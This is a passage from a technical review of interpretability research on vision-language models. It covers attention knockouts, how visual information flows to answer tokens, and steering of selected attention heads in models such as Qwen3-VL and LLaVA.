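The second stage also depended on the word. For questions about an object's attributes or category, much more image information went to the correct option than to the wrong one. Blocking the last position from attending to the correct option then lowered the answer's probability, while blocking the wrong option raised it. For questions about relations, such as "Is the door to the right or to the left of the bed?", the image information went mostly to words other than the options, and blocking the correct option did little. Word order probably explains the difference.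 "Wood or metal" comes at the end of its question, so these words can attend to everything before them, whereas "right" comes before "bed" and can't attend to it.

A practical test by Zhang and colleagues supports this account. They deleted all image tokens from the last 20 layers of a 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.6 model. Accuracy stayed the same, and the model ran about 40% faster. The text positions evidently held the information needed for these short answers by the middle of the network.

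### Describing an image in full

Describing an image takes more visual information than answering a question in one word. In *What's in the Image?*, Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024) gave the model InternVL2-76B 80 photographs and the request "describe the image". They then used a language model to list the objects in the normal description and in the one produced after a knockout, and to match the two lists. The F1 score combines the share of the original objects that remain in the new description with the share of the new description's objects that were in the original. Even a nearly harmless knockout scored only about 0.8, because the language model didn't always list the same objects, so about 0.8 is the practical maximum.

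When the words of the description could not attend to the image in any layer, the score fell to 0.4. They could still attend to the request, which had taken in visual information. For a photograph of pigeons with a bagel and a plastic spoon, the model mentioned a pigeon but neither the bagel nor the spoon. It described a man in a white military cap as a person in a black cap. The request's positions had passed on the subject of the picture and some of its setting, but had lost small objects and colours.

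The words "describe the image" are the same for every picture, so any difference between descriptions must come from the picture. Kaduri and colleagues measured what the model stores at the positions of these words by keeping only those stored states, discarding the image, and asking new yes-or-no questions. The model correctly answered 73.5% of questions about the type of scene, compared with 83.5% when it had the whole image. On questions about colour it scored 46.7%, no better than guessing, compared with 86.7% with the image. Adding back the 5% of image tokens that had received the most attention raised the colour score to 80.0%. The states stored for the request therefore summarise the scene but lack details such as colour, which the model gets from the image tokens.

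Kaduri and colleagues also tried the opposite knockout, in which the request could not attend to the image but the words of the description could. The score was zero, and in their examples the model's output was an apology and a statement that it could not describe images. They take this as proof that the request's positions are essential, which is right for this model and this request, but it doesn't show that all visual information passes through those positions. A request without any trace of an image may resemble a prompt sent without one, which the model has learned to refuse. The score would then measure whether the model attempts a description rather than how much of the image it could still use.

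Access to the image mattered most in the middle layers. When the model had access to the image only in layers 20 to 40, the score was between 0.75 and 0.81, about as high as it could be. In the same part of the network, attention from an object's name peaked on or right next to that object in almost 73% of cases. This is consistent with the model returning to the image for each object it mentions.

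### Choosing between two descriptions of a video

*From Vision to Language* (Testa, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested which words of a prompt need access to the visual input when the prompt already contains the possible answers. A model saw a video and two Italian sentences and had to choose the correct sentence. The false one, called a foil, differed from the true one in a single respect. In one pair, a girl walks on a carpet or on a path; in another, she is upset because of a cockroach or a loud noise; in a third, she hands over a pizza right after or right before cutting it. There were 1,600 pairs each for spatial, causal and temporal relations, about 100 videos.

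They tested Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-OneVision, each with 7 billion parameters. For each pair of sentences, they inserted each sentence as the model's response and added up the log-probabilities of its tokens. The sentence with the higher total counted as the model's choice. They then blocked one region of the prompt from attending to the video in all layers. The table gives the flip rate, the percentage of pairs for which the choice changed.

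| Model and relation | Instruction | Option A | Option B | All user text | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, spatial | 8.2 | 17.6 | 15.0 | 26.4 | 8.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, causal | 4.7 | 14.6 | 10.9 | 21.6 | 4.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, temporal | 8.3 | 14.6 | 12.1 | 18.8 | 6.1 |
| LLaVA-OneVision, spatial | 8.1 | 24.6 | 16.5 | 23.8 | 4.5 |
| LLaVA-OneVision, causal | 5.4 | 19.1 | 17.5 | 20.1 | 3.2 |
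| LLaVA-OneVision, temporal | 9.3 | 18.9 | 10.8 | 23.8 | 5.6 |

Access to the video mattered much more for the options than for the instruction ("Choose the correct description") or the response. This fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that image information goes to the answer options when a question offers them. In line with this, blocking all of the user's text from attending to the video lowered Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy on causal pairs by 15.5 points, from 81%. The model scored 62% without any video, so the knockout removed most of the video's benefit, even though the response could still attend to it.

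A flip can turn a wrong choice into a right one, so flip rates overstate the harm. Blocking the instruction changed 8.2% of Qwen2.5-VL's choices on spatial pairs but barely changed its accuracy (+0.06 points). Blocking a single option also makes the comparison uneven, because only the other option has received information from the video. This may be why blocking option A changed slightly more of LLaVA-OneVision's spatial choices than blocking all of the text, while reducing accuracy less (7.9 points against 10.6).

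Option A had a higher flip rate than option B in every row, although the true sentence was assigned to A or B at random. The causal mask may explain this, because it blocks attention to later words. When option B can't attend to the video, it can still get visual information from the words of option A, but option A can't get it from option B.

Testa and colleagues then blocked only certain words in the options from accessing the video. Blocking nouns consistently caused some of the largest drops in the sentences' log-probabilities. In LLaVA-OneVision, the largest drops often came from blocking the words that distinguish the two options, such as "carpet" and "path", especially when these words were in the true sentence. Verbs mattered more for temporal pairs than for the other two kinds of pairs. This makes sense, because a model has to recognise actions before it can put them in order.

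These word results are weaker evidence than the flip rates. In Qwen2.5-VL, blocking a class of words lowered the log-probability of both the true sentence and the foil. If both fall equally, the sentences have become less likely but the model distinguishes them as well as before. The classes also contain different numbers of tokens, and blocking more positions removes more of the video. In a check with English translations of 200 pairs per relation, nouns remained central, but verbs had less effect on temporal pairs than in Italian.

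The sentence scores on temporal pairs also understate how well the two models can identify the order of events. With the video available, the models chose the true sentence in only 43% and 44% of these pairs, worse than guessing, but they scored 77% and 73% when they answered with the letter A or B instead.

Testa and colleagues traced part of the problem to the wording. Without the video, Qwen2.5-VL chose the true sentence in 82% of pairs where it contained "before" but in only 42% where it contained "after", so it favoured "before" regardless of what had happened. The models did worst when the true sentence contained "while", choosing it in only 13% and 17% of cases even with the video. Such pairs made up 523 of the 1,600, and without them the models' accuracy would rise to about 58% and 57%. The knockouts on temporal pairs thus interfered with choices that often depended on a preference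 for certain words, so they provide little evidence of how the models use a video to work out the order of events.

All of these tests blocked the flow of information from the video to the words. To test the opposite direction, Testa and colleagues put the text before the video in Qwen2.5-VL's prompt and blocked the video's tokens from attending to the text. The effects were weaker. Blocking all of the text had a visible effect, but blocking a single option made hardly any difference.

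### Writing an answer step by step

If a model attends to the image again for each object it describes, it should matter when it loses access to the image. Osaka and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-VL-32B, mainly on counting questions about computer-drawn scenes with a few coloured shapes or about photographs. The model either answered directly or first reasoned step by step in up to 120 words. The researchers blocked attention to the image either while the model processed the question or from a chosen point in the answer onwards, keeping everything the model had computed before that point.

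Direct answers depended on the image only while the model processed the question. Blocking attention from the question's positions to the image reduced accuracy, unless the block began late in the network (at about layer 44 of 64 for the drawn scenes and layer 24 for the photographs). Accuracy did not fall when the block applied to the answer's positions instead, whichever layers it covered.

Step-by-step answers became less accurate when the model lost access to the image while answering. For the drawn scenes, blocking the image after 32 tokens caused about two thirds as much loss as blocking it near the start, and blocking it after 64 tokens caused little. The loss disappeared when the researchers kept the instruction to reason but made the model begin with its final answer, so the instruction itself was not responsible. On the photographs, step-by-step answers depended on the image even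 though they were no more accurate than direct ones. Step-by-step and direct answers differ in length and amount of computation as well as in reasoning, so the comparison doesn't show which of these creates the dependence.

Blocking the image during a step-by-step answer did not reduce accuracy when the prompt already gave the needed details by listing every object with its colour, but not the count. With the image blocked, accuracy did fall when the list left out the colours or was replaced with unrelated text of the same length.

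Osaka and colleagues then tested whether the model's own words could have the same effect. They asked which quarter of a drawing contained the only red triangle, supplied the correct reply, and then asked how many blue objects were in that quarter. The reply gives only the triangle's location, so the model has to work out the other objects' colours as it answers. The researchers placed the block either just before the model first named the colour of another object in the quarter or just after it had written enough to determine the count. The earlier block lowered accuracy by 16.7 points, and the later one lowered it by 0.0.

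Blocking attention might do harm just by disturbing the model, so they also swapped the image's content at the same two points. They replaced the stored keys and values of the image tokens in every layer with those from a second drawing, in which different colours in that quarter gave a different count, and left the stored states of the text unchanged. Before the model had named the colours, the swap made it give the second drawing's count more often, so its answer at that point depended on what the image tokens contained. The swap had no such effect after the model had named the colours. Swapping in the states of the same drawing reproduced the text exactly in every case they checked, and recolouring an object outside the quarter lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points, within the margin of error.

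This doesn't prove that the model stops needing the image because it has written the colours down, since the second point also comes later in the answer, when the model may already have settled on a count. Another experiment shows that the visible words are not the whole explanation. Osaka and colleagues took the first 64 tokens of an answer and had the model continue from them with the image blocked for the rest of the answer. In one run, the model had access to the image while it processed the question, and in the other it did not.

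| Source of the first 64 tokens | Image available while processing the question | Accuracy without block | Accuracy with block | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A run with the image available | Yes | 87% | 81% | 6 points |
| A run with the image available | No | 80% | 66% | 14 points |
| A run without it | Yes | 83% | 67% | 16 points |
| A run without it | No | 69% | 33% | 36 points |

The words are identical in each pair of rows, but the model's performance dropped more when it had processed the question without the image. The stored states of the text must therefore have contained some information from the image that the words themselves did not.

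Parts of this pattern also appeared in a second model, InternVL3-14B. Losing access to the image hurt its step-by-step answers but not its direct answers. However, in the task with two questions, the kind of added text made little difference, and whether the question had had access to the image mattered only at the start of the answer. Osaka and colleagues ran the swap and the comparison of the two points only on Qwen2.5-VL-32B and only with drawn scenes.

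### When blocking a link changes nothing

In several of these experiments, researchers could block some links without lowering the model's performance. The model may not use those links, but there are other possible explanations.

A third position can relay information around a blocked link. Abhinandan and colleagues point out that when the answer position is blocked from attending to the question, it can still attend to the positions in between, all of which hold the question's content. When they put the question before the image, accuracy fell by 9.6 points with the image blocked for the answer position alone, and by 20.4 points with it blocked for the whole stretch after the question. Relays can also lie further back in the prompt, as Guo and colleagues found for earlier questions about the same picture.

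The information may also exist in two places, so that losing one copy has no effect, or the model may switch to a route it doesn't normally use. Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, designed an experiment to separate what a model uses from what it could use. They chose pairs of images for which the same question has different answers. While Qwen3-VL-4B processed the first image, they replaced the vectors of all the question's tokens, in every layer, with those from the second image. The image tokens then supported one answer and the question tokens the other, so the model's choice showed which it relied on. Separately, they blocked links in all layers. The table shows their results on photographs.

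| Task | Answers that followed the text | Accuracy change: last position blocked from image | Accuracy change: text blocked from image | Accuracy change: last position blocked from text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name an object | 3.3% | +1.4 | −2.7 | +2.1 |
| State how two objects are placed | 91.4% | −1.5 | −34.9 | −1.5 |
| State where in the picture an object is | 89.9% | +3.6 | −18.3 | −1.6 |

When naming an object, the model almost always followed the image tokens, so the last position normally takes the object's identity directly from them. Yet blocking that link did not impair naming. To explain this, Salazar and colleagues replaced the image with noise and inserted the text vectors from a run with the real image. The model then named the object correctly in 81.9% of cases. The text vectors therefore also carried the object's identity, and the model used them when the direct link was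 blocked.

The last column is harder to interpret. The model relied on the text for the two spatial tasks, but blocking the last position from attending to the text lowered the score by less than two points. Salazar and colleagues suspect that the prompt's special tokens, which they had not blocked, relayed the information. The model may also have switched to the direct route, a question they leave open.

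The replacement method also has a weakness. Text vectors don't normally contradict the image, and the model may weigh the two differently when they conflict than when they agree. But the method does show that the text vectors had no effect in one task and were decisive in another, which a knockout alone would have missed for object naming.

The results also help reconcile two earlier findings about LLaVA-1.5. Zhang and colleagues found that visual information reaches the answer through the question, whereas Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, found that it passes directly from the image to the last position. Neo, Ong and colleagues asked open questions about objects, such as "What is on the bed?", and supplied "It is a" as the start of the answer. Half of Zhang and colleagues' question types listed the options.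 In Qwen3-VL-4B, Salazar and colleagues found that listing the possible answers shifted object naming from the direct route towards the text, so the two earlier findings can both be right for their own questions.

Averages can also hide effects, because answers that become wrong may cancel out answers that become right. Small samples can hide them too. By Osaka and colleagues' formula, the true rate of change could be as high as 3.6% even if none of 100 answers changes.

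A large loss is easier to interpret, but the missing information may not be its only cause, because a knockout, like a mixed run, also puts the model into an unfamiliar state. It helps to compare the result with that of blocking the same number of other links, or to use a swap like the one by Osaka and colleagues, which supplies different content instead of none.

### Blocking a few layers or all of them

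The number of blocked layers changes what a knockout measures. Neo and colleagues asked LLaVA-1.5 about objects in 100 photographs and blocked the last position from attending to the object's patches and those next to them. The table gives the share of correct answers that stayed correct.

| Blocked layers | Correct answers that survived |
|---|---|
| 1–10 | 100% |
| 5–14 | 99% |
| 11–20 | 90% |
| 15–24 | 82% |
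| 21–31 | 89% |
| All | 67% |

Blocking the direct link in all layers eliminated 33% of the answers, whereas blocking it in a single window of layers eliminated at most 18%. When only some layers are blocked, the last position can still take in the object in earlier or later layers, so a window underestimates how much the answer depends on the link as a whole. Blocking all layers avoids this problem but can't show which layers carry the information. It also takes the model further from its normal operation and makes it more likely to use a fallback.

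Blocking a window of layers also locates an effect less precisely than it appears to on a graph. With nine layers per window, the second drop that Zhang and colleagues found near layer 10 comes from blocking roughly layers 6 to 14. They tried windows of 1 to 15 layers on one type of question. As the window widened, the two drops grew and gradually merged into one, because a wide window covers both stages. The evidence therefore supports the order of the stages better than any exact boundary between them.

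Testa and colleagues blocked links in all layers at once, so their layer-by-layer results do not show where video information enters the options. They obtained these results by applying the model's output module to the intermediate vectors of each layer, a technique known as the logit lens. Blocking the options from attending to the video made the most difference in the late layers, where the preference for one sentence becomes readable, but the video information may have entered the options much earlier. Zhang and colleagues blocked links in windows of layers, which does locate the transfer, and they place it in the lower half of the network.

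Finally, all these experiments blocked every head in a layer. A layer's heads can do different things, and blocking them together can't show whether a few of them account for the loss. To test this, researchers can block only selected heads and compare the result with blocking the same number of randomly chosen heads.

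## Redirecting attention to another image region

Attention steering redirects chosen attention heads to a different part of the image while leaving the image and question unchanged. If heads are redirected from a cup to a blue plate and the model now answers "blue", its answer has changed to match the region those heads attend to. Because the inputs are the same, the result concerns only the effect of attention on the answer. A knockout tests the same effect but only removes information. Steering replaces that information with information from another region, so a researcher can predict the new answer as well as the loss of the old one.

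### Keeping the old map for a new word

An early example comes from image generators, where the words of the prompt supply the keys and values. Changing one word usually changes the whole picture, even if the generator starts from the same random noise. In *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control* (2022), Hertz, Mokady and colleagues prevented this by running the old and new prompts side by side and copying the cross-attention maps from the old run into the new one. If the prompt changes from "a cup on a table" to "a bowl on a table", the image positions that drew on "cup" draw on "bowl" with the same weights. The values come from the new word, so a bowl appears where the cup was, and the table stays in place.

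The new picture is Y(bowl, M(cup)) in the notation of the cup question. The map largely fixes the layout, and the new word's value vector supplies the content. The separation is imperfect because the map also follows the old object's outline. Hertz and colleagues could therefore copy the maps for only the early steps of generation, which keeps the composition but lets the new object take its own shape.

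Prompts sometimes name an object that should not appear in the image, such as the cucumber in "His vest is as green as a cucumber." In *When Chekhov's Gun Fires Anyway*, Huang, Kim and colleagues (2026) collected 698 prompts in which a negation, a character's thoughts, a comparison or a blocked view should keep the named object out of the scene or out of plain sight. Eight generators got this wrong in 41% to 73% of their images.

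In three open models, the researchers compared each prompt with a version that requests the object, such as "His vest is green, and he holds a cucumber". The object's name received 83% to 90% as much attention in the original prompt as in the version that requested it. Words such as "no" and "imagines" received 60% to 76% as much attention as an ordinary word. The error occurred more often when the object's name received more attention. In FLUX.1-dev, the error rate rose from 44% of images at the lowest attention shares to 77% at the highest.

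Huang and colleagues measured attention without changing it, so these figures don't show that attention causes the error. The text encoder also processes "no horse" before the generator does, so the value vector for "horse" may already differ from the one produced when the prompt requests a horse. Reducing the attention weight on "horse" while leaving the rest of the prompt unchanged would directly test whether attention causes the error. The available evidence from interventions comes from changing the prompt's wording. Errors became much rarer when a rewriting program dropped the object's name from the prompt. When it kept the name, even to state that the object was absent, 38% to 84% of the images still had the error.

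### Exchanging the maps of two points

Molmo-7B counts objects by writing the coordinates of each one before giving the total, so its output can be compared directly with its attention map. In *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026) located the centre of the model's attention on the image as it wrote each pair of coordinates. The centre was closest to the written coordinates in layer 19, although the model's training included no supervision of attention.

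To test whether the coordinates depend on the attention map, Haputhanthri and colleagues picked two points, A and B, from the same count and replaced A's map with B's while the model was writing A's coordinates. They did this one layer at a time and measured how much more likely B's coordinates became. The effect peaked sharply in layer 19, where a small group of heads each had a significant effect. Removing these heads, which they call search heads, made the model considerably worse at its task. Both maps came from the model's own run on the same picture, so the replacement was at least a map that the model can produce.

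Exchanging the two maps made the model point to B where A was due and to A where B was due. If the third map in a count is replaced by the seventh, the model points to the seventh object and goes on to the eighth, skipping the third to sixth. If the seventh map is replaced by the third, the model returns to the third object, then carries on with the seventh. The map thus determines where the model points at that step, but the model also tracks how far it has counted.

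Tasks that ask for coordinates are an unusually favourable case because the answer is itself a location. For an answer such as "red", a head has to retrieve the colour as well as attend to the right place.

### Spreading attention while keeping its total

*Seen but Unsaid* (Zhang, 2026) tested Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B on matching across two images. The first image had a marked reference and the second had four candidates, and the model had to choose the candidate that matched the reference. The three tasks were finding an exact copy of an abstract shape, finding the same physical point in two photographs of one scene, and finding the corresponding part of another object of the same kind. The encoder processes each image separately, so the comparison has to happen in the language model, where tokens of the second image can attend to the first.

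Zhang picked the heads in which candidates attended most strongly to their counterparts in the first image, 32 in Qwen3-VL and 16 in InternVL3.5. One intervention blocked this attention. Two others kept the total amount of attention the same, but one spread it evenly over the first image and the other shuffled it among the image tokens. The table shows the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, on 500 items per task.

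| Model and task | Accuracy before | Spread evenly | Shuffled | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, exact copies | 41.2% | 17.2 | 18.2 | 17.4 |
| Qwen3-VL, same scene | 76.2% | 32.2 | 31.8 | 21.2 |
| Qwen3-VL, object parts | 46.6% | 2.2 | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| InternVL3.5, exact copies | 48.6% | 20.2 | 22.0 | 22.4 |
| InternVL3.5, same scene | 53.6% | 16.8 | 14.6 | 16.2 |
| InternVL3.5, object parts | 34.8% | −0.8 | −0.6 | −0.6 |

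Ten random head sets and three sets with similar amounts of attention served as controls, and none of them lowered accuracy by more than 6.8 points. Spreading the attention of 32 heads reduced Qwen3-VL's accuracy on exact copies to the 25% expected from guessing. The amount of attention on the first image did not change, so the drop came from where in that image the attention fell.

The knockout would have been weaker evidence because it can do harm by putting the model into an unfamiliar state. In Qwen3-VL on exact copies, blocking attention pushed the length of the internal vectors outside its usual range in 49% of items. Among the items that stayed within the range, accuracy fell by only 3.1 points, compared with 17.4 across all items. With even or shuffled attention, at least 94% of items stayed within the range, and their accuracy fell as much as it did overall.

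The untrained models hardly used these heads to match the parts of different objects. Zhang trained only the heads' queries and keys on 2,000 such examples, and Qwen3-VL's accuracy rose from 43.0% to 71.2% on a separate test set. An adapter that could change the attention computation in every layer reached 79.2%. To measure how much of the larger adapter's gain came from attention in the same heads, Zhang copied these heads' attention maps from the model trained with that adapter into the untrained one. This recovered 35% to 51% of the gain in Qwen3-VL and 21% to 30% in InternVL3.5, depending on the training run, whereas random sets of heads recovered at most 7%.

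Putting the old maps back into the trained model removed much less of the gain, 13% to 17% in Qwen3-VL and 2% to 5% in InternVL3.5. As with the backup heads in GPT-2, inserting the maps and removing them give different estimates of how much they matter. The new maps help a model that has no other source of improvement, but the trained model can produce most of the gain in other ways.

### Turning up attention to the whole image

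A researcher can also raise attention to the image without choosing a region. Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B with reinforcement learning to play simple games and search for objects in simulated rooms. The model also improved by up to about 11 points at answering questions about still images from these tasks, such as how many holes a frozen lake had. During training, the average attention on an image token, relative to the average over all tokens, rose from 0.340 to 0.358.

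They then tested whether more attention to the image would help the untrained model. They added a constant λ to its attention scores:

A′ = softmax(QKᵀ / √d + M + λG)

M is the usual mask, and G is 1 for image tokens and 0 for words. λ was chosen by cross-validation from nine values between 0 and 5. The table gives the accuracy of the untrained model.

| Where the constant was added | FrozenLake | EzPoints | Sokoban | Navigation |
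|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 28.89% | 82.22% | 25.00% | 78.75% |
| Image tokens, deep layers | 33.89% | 83.33% | 27.86% | 80.50% |
| Image tokens, shallow layers | 31.67% | 81.67% | 26.43% | 79.00% |
| Text tokens, deep layers | 23.33% | 77.78% | 24.29% | 78.75% |
| All prompt tokens, deep layers | 30.56% | 81.67% | 26.43% | 78.88% |

Extra attention to the image in the deep layers helped in all four environments, while extra attention to the text hurt or made no difference. But the gains were small, from 1.1 to 5.0 points. All the EzPoints scores are multiples of 1/180, which suggests a test set of 180 questions. If so, the gain there was two more correct answers.

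The result shows that raising attention to the image can improve answers, but not that reinforcement learning works this way. Training raised relative attention to the image by only about 5%. When Zhang, Liao and colleagues let the model learn λ, relative attention to the image in Sokoban rose by 54%, from 0.411 to 0.632. They also added a fixed constant to versions of the model saved during training. This improved the FrozenLake answers by 3.9 to 7.8 points, so training had not already achieved what the constant does. The reverse experiment is missing. It would return the trained model's attention to its old level and measure how much of the gain disappears.

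Like Li and Zhang's change to the caption's weights, the constant leaves the ratios among the image tokens' attention weights in a layer unchanged, so it can't shift a head's attention from the plate to the cup.

### Pointing heads at a comic panel

The most striking steering result comes from comic strips. Gandikota and Bau (2026), in *Gaze Heads*, gave Qwen3-VL-8B strips of six panels and asked about each panel in turn. They scored each of the model's 1,152 heads by how well its attention followed the question:

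gaze score = (A₁₁ + A₂₂ + … + A₆₆) / 6

Here Aₖₖ is the attention from the last prompt position to panel k when the question is about panel k. A head scores highly only if it attends strongly to the image and directs that attention to the right panel. Most of the 100 highest-scoring heads were in layers 20 to 28 of 36. While the model described a strip freely, these heads' attention moved from panel to panel along with the text.

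Gandikota and Bau steered the 100 heads by adding a large constant to their scores for one panel and subtracting it for the other panels. They then asked the model for the main event of the strip without naming a panel, and another language model judged which panel each answer described. Across 500 strips, with each panel targeted once, the answer matched the target in 83.1% of cases, compared with 16.7% by chance. Steering 100 random heads from layers 20 to 35 gave 14.6%. Steering all 1,152 heads gave 0.9%, because the model stopped producing sensible text.

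Redirecting the heads also worked while the model was writing. When the target changed every 50 tokens, the model described the panels in close to the order in which they were targeted (rank correlation 0.87). It still numbered its paragraphs 1, 2, 3, whichever panel it was describing, so the numbering evidently doesn't depend on these heads.

Redirecting the same heads also worked on photographs. With their attention directed to an object's box, the model named that object in 76.5% of cases, compared with 25.9% for random heads. Other sizes of Qwen3-VL and three other models reached 63% to 73% on comics with their own gaze heads. Two LLaVA models reached only 35% and 39%, and Bunny-3B reached 8%. All three were trained with a frozen image encoder, and Gandikota and Bau suggest this may explain the difference, but the models differ in other ways too.

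When Gandikota and Bau drew the random heads from the half of the network with the lowest gaze scores, steering them succeeded in 38.6% of cases, more than twice the chance rate. Steering heads that hardly follow the question can thus still change the answer, and a single random set is weak evidence of how often this happens.

### Twelve ways of choosing the heads

*Retrieval Heads Meet Vision* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2026) looked for attention heads that link a description to the image region it refers to, and tested them by masking instead of steering. Masking the top 20 of these visual retrieval heads reduced accuracy at locating the described object by up to 80 points, while masking 20 random heads had little effect. These results can't be compared directly with those of *Gaze Heads* because the two studies used different selection methods, tasks and interventions.

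Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, therefore put both ways of selecting heads through the same two tests, mainly on Qwen3-VL-8B. Both rank heads by their attention to a target region:

selection score = E[ (1/|R|) Σᵢ Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ ], with i in R and j in T

T contains the image tokens of the target region, R contains the positions whose attention the researcher reads, and E is the average over examples. Kadir and Sonntag varied the question, the positions in R, and the images. The question either gave the position of a panel or named an object ("Find the truck."). They read attention from the last position of the prompt, from the words of the question, or from the words of the answer. The images were comic panels or photographs, in rows of six. In each of the 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 settings, they took the 100 heads with the highest scores. The gaze score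 corresponds to questions about position, with attention read from the last position of the prompt.

Which heads rank in the top 100 depends heavily on the type of question and where the attention is read, and less on the type of image. Two random halves of the same data shared 96 to 99 of their top 100 heads. Replacing comics with photographs left a median of 84 heads in common, changing the type of question left 55, and changing where the attention was read left 49.

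For the steering test, the model saw four photographs in a 2 × 2 grid and chose among four lettered answers, one for each cell. With c for the correct answer, d for a random wrong one and S for the set of heads:

steering score = E[ P(c | S pointed at the cell of c) − P(c | S pointed at the cell of d) ]

To point the heads at the chosen cell, Kadir and Sonntag added 10,000 to the heads' attention scores for that cell and subtracted 10,000 from those for the rest of the image, as in the published code for *Gaze Heads*. If the intervention disturbs the model equally in both directions, the disturbance cancels out. A score of 1 would mean that the heads fully control the answer, and a score of 0 would mean that where they point has no effect on it.

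For the masking test, the model saw one photograph and chose which of four things it showed, with S blocked from attending to the image:

necessity score = E[ drop in P(c) on a matching photograph − drop in P(c) on an unrelated photograph ]

The unrelated photograph showed none of the four options. The model was close to guessing on that photograph with or without the mask, so the score is in effect the drop on the matching photograph.

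They compared each set with 20 random sets that had the same number of heads in every layer. For the two sets with the highest necessity scores, they also ran the masking test on 250 random sets. The table gives both scores, with the mean steering score of the random sets in brackets. The random sets' mean necessity scores were all within 0.005 of zero.

| Question, and where attention was read | Steering, comics | Steering, photographs | Necessity, comics | Necessity, photographs |
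|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of a panel, last position of prompt | −0.003 (−0.039) | 0.159 (0.092) | −0.009 | −0.002 |
| Position of a panel, words of question | 0.139 (0.061) | 0.169 (−0.056) | 0.043 | 0.036 |
| Position of a panel, words of answer | 0.033 (−0.079) | 0.073 (0.025) | 0.017 | 0.038 |
| Name of an object, last position of prompt | −0.303 (0.303) | −0.132 (0.257) | 0.002 | −0.002 |
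| Name of an object, words of question | 0.173 (−0.086) | 0.148 (0.147) | 0.116 | 0.126 |
| Name of an object, words of answer | 0.078 (0.173) | 0.102 (0.084) | 0.030 | 0.010 |

No selected set of heads steered the answer significantly better than the random sets it was compared with. Scores for individual random sets ranged from −0.34 to 0.84, so comparing against only one could make the same 100 heads look excellent or useless. Neither the layers of the random heads nor the amount of attention they normally pay to the image explained these differences. For two of the selected sets, redirecting attention to a cell pushed the answer away from that cell.

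With masking, all four sets chosen from the question's words outperformed all 20 of their random sets, but none of the four chosen from the last position did. After a correction for testing 12 settings, only the two sets from questions that named an object remained significant. They scored 17 to 19 standard deviations above the mean of their 250 random sets.

Masking 100 heads might simply damage the model, so Kadir and Sonntag also masked attention sinks, whole layers, and random sets of up to 400 heads. None of these masks scored above 0.025. Masking the 100 heads that attend most to the image scored −0.002, another case in which strong attention doesn't mean the answer depends on it.

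The model depends only partly on the heads chosen from the question's words. Masking the stronger sets lowered the probability of the correct answer from 0.995 to about 0.88, so the model would still usually have been right. A stricter test compared hiding the correct cell of a grid from the heads with hiding another cell. Out of a maximum possible score of 0.716, heads chosen from the words of the question or the answer scored 0.18 to 0.38, and heads chosen from the last position scored at most 0.007.

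The location of the effect is consistent with the knockout experiments on LLaVA. Masking the stronger set from photographs only at the question and the options scored 0.140, the same as masking it everywhere, while masking it only at the last position scored 0.000. But the question listed the possible answers, and Salazar and colleagues found that such lists make object naming rely less on the direct route and more on the text. The heads chosen from the last position might matter more for an open-ended question.

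### The strength of the push

Kadir and Sonntag obtained the steering result with a very large constant taken from earlier work. Such a constant shifts a head's attention to the chosen cell, but it also removes the head's attention to the words. Suppose a head gives 10% of its attention to the chosen cell, 30% to the rest of the image and 60% to the words. Adding 3 to the scores for the cell and subtracting 3 from those for the rest of the image gives the cell 77%, the words 23% and the rest of the image under 1%. With 10,000 instead of 3, the cell gets all the attention. When 100 heads stop attending to the prompt, part of the effect on the answer may be unrelated to the chosen cell, and that part may differ from one random set of heads to another.

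A small pilot study supports this explanation. With a constant of 3, the two sets that came from questions naming an object and were read at the question's words had steering scores of 0.869 and 0.789, while their random sets averaged −0.103 and 0.204. The setting used for *Gaze Heads* scored higher than its random sets on comics (0.308 against −0.134) but not on photographs (0.027 against 0.072). Kadir and Sonntag tried only five random sets in each case, so a set no better than random would score higher than all five one time in six.

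Gandikota and Bau also varied the constant. Steering succeeded in 33.2% of cases with a constant of 1 and in 79.8% with a constant of 10, which is already large enough to give the chosen panel nearly all of a head's attention. They tested no values between 1 and 10, the range where the pilot found the clearest difference between selected and random heads.

### Why heads can steer an answer without being needed

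Suppose the model gets evidence about the cup's colour by two routes. The question's words add 2 points to "red", and some heads at the last position add another 3. If we mask the heads, the answer is still "red", which leads by 2 points. If we instead redirect their attention to the blue plate, they add 3 points to "blue", which beats "red" by 3 to 2. So redirecting the heads can change the answer even though the model doesn't need them to answer correctly.

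*How VLMs Plan What's Next* (Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern in Qwen3-VL-8B. The model received a strip of panels, each with a shape and a letter, and had to name the letter inside a given shape. The researchers copied the queries of 32 heads from a run in which the answer was in a different panel, so the heads attended to that panel's position. In 74.0% of cases, the model then gave the letter at that position in the current image, not the one from the run that supplied the queries. When the researchers blocked the same 32 heads from attending to the image, 88.2% of the answers stayed the same, because positions between the shape's name and the answer had also picked up information about the letter. When they blocked both routes, only 2.6% of the answers stayed the same.

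Forcing a head to attend to a region can also give it a role that it doesn't normally have. A random head that usually attends little to the cup will pass on some information about it if we add a large constant to the head's attention scores for that region. Successful steering shows that the model can use this information, but not that the head provides it in an ordinary run.

Kadir and Sonntag's findings therefore weaken the inference in earlier work that heads have a special role because steering them succeeds and steering one random set fails. In a broader set of tests on Qwen3-VL-8B, a random set reached 73% of the steering score of heads selected as in *Gaze Heads*. On eight other models, however, the random sets scored near zero or below, while the selected heads scored above zero on seven.

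The 83.1% result on comic strips still holds for those 100 heads. Kadir and Sonntag used grids of photographs and lettered answers, and did not repeat the comic test with many random sets. On the comics, Gandikota and Bau's random sets of 10 to 200 heads from layers 20 to 35 reached only 10% to 16%, although the set drawn from low-scoring heads reached 38.6%. The masking results support the idea behind visual retrieval heads more directly. Park and colleagues favour measuring attention from the words of the answer. This gave low necessity scores in the main test on Qwen3-VL-8B, but higher ones in the stricter test with grids, and scores of 0.133 to 0.388 on five other models.

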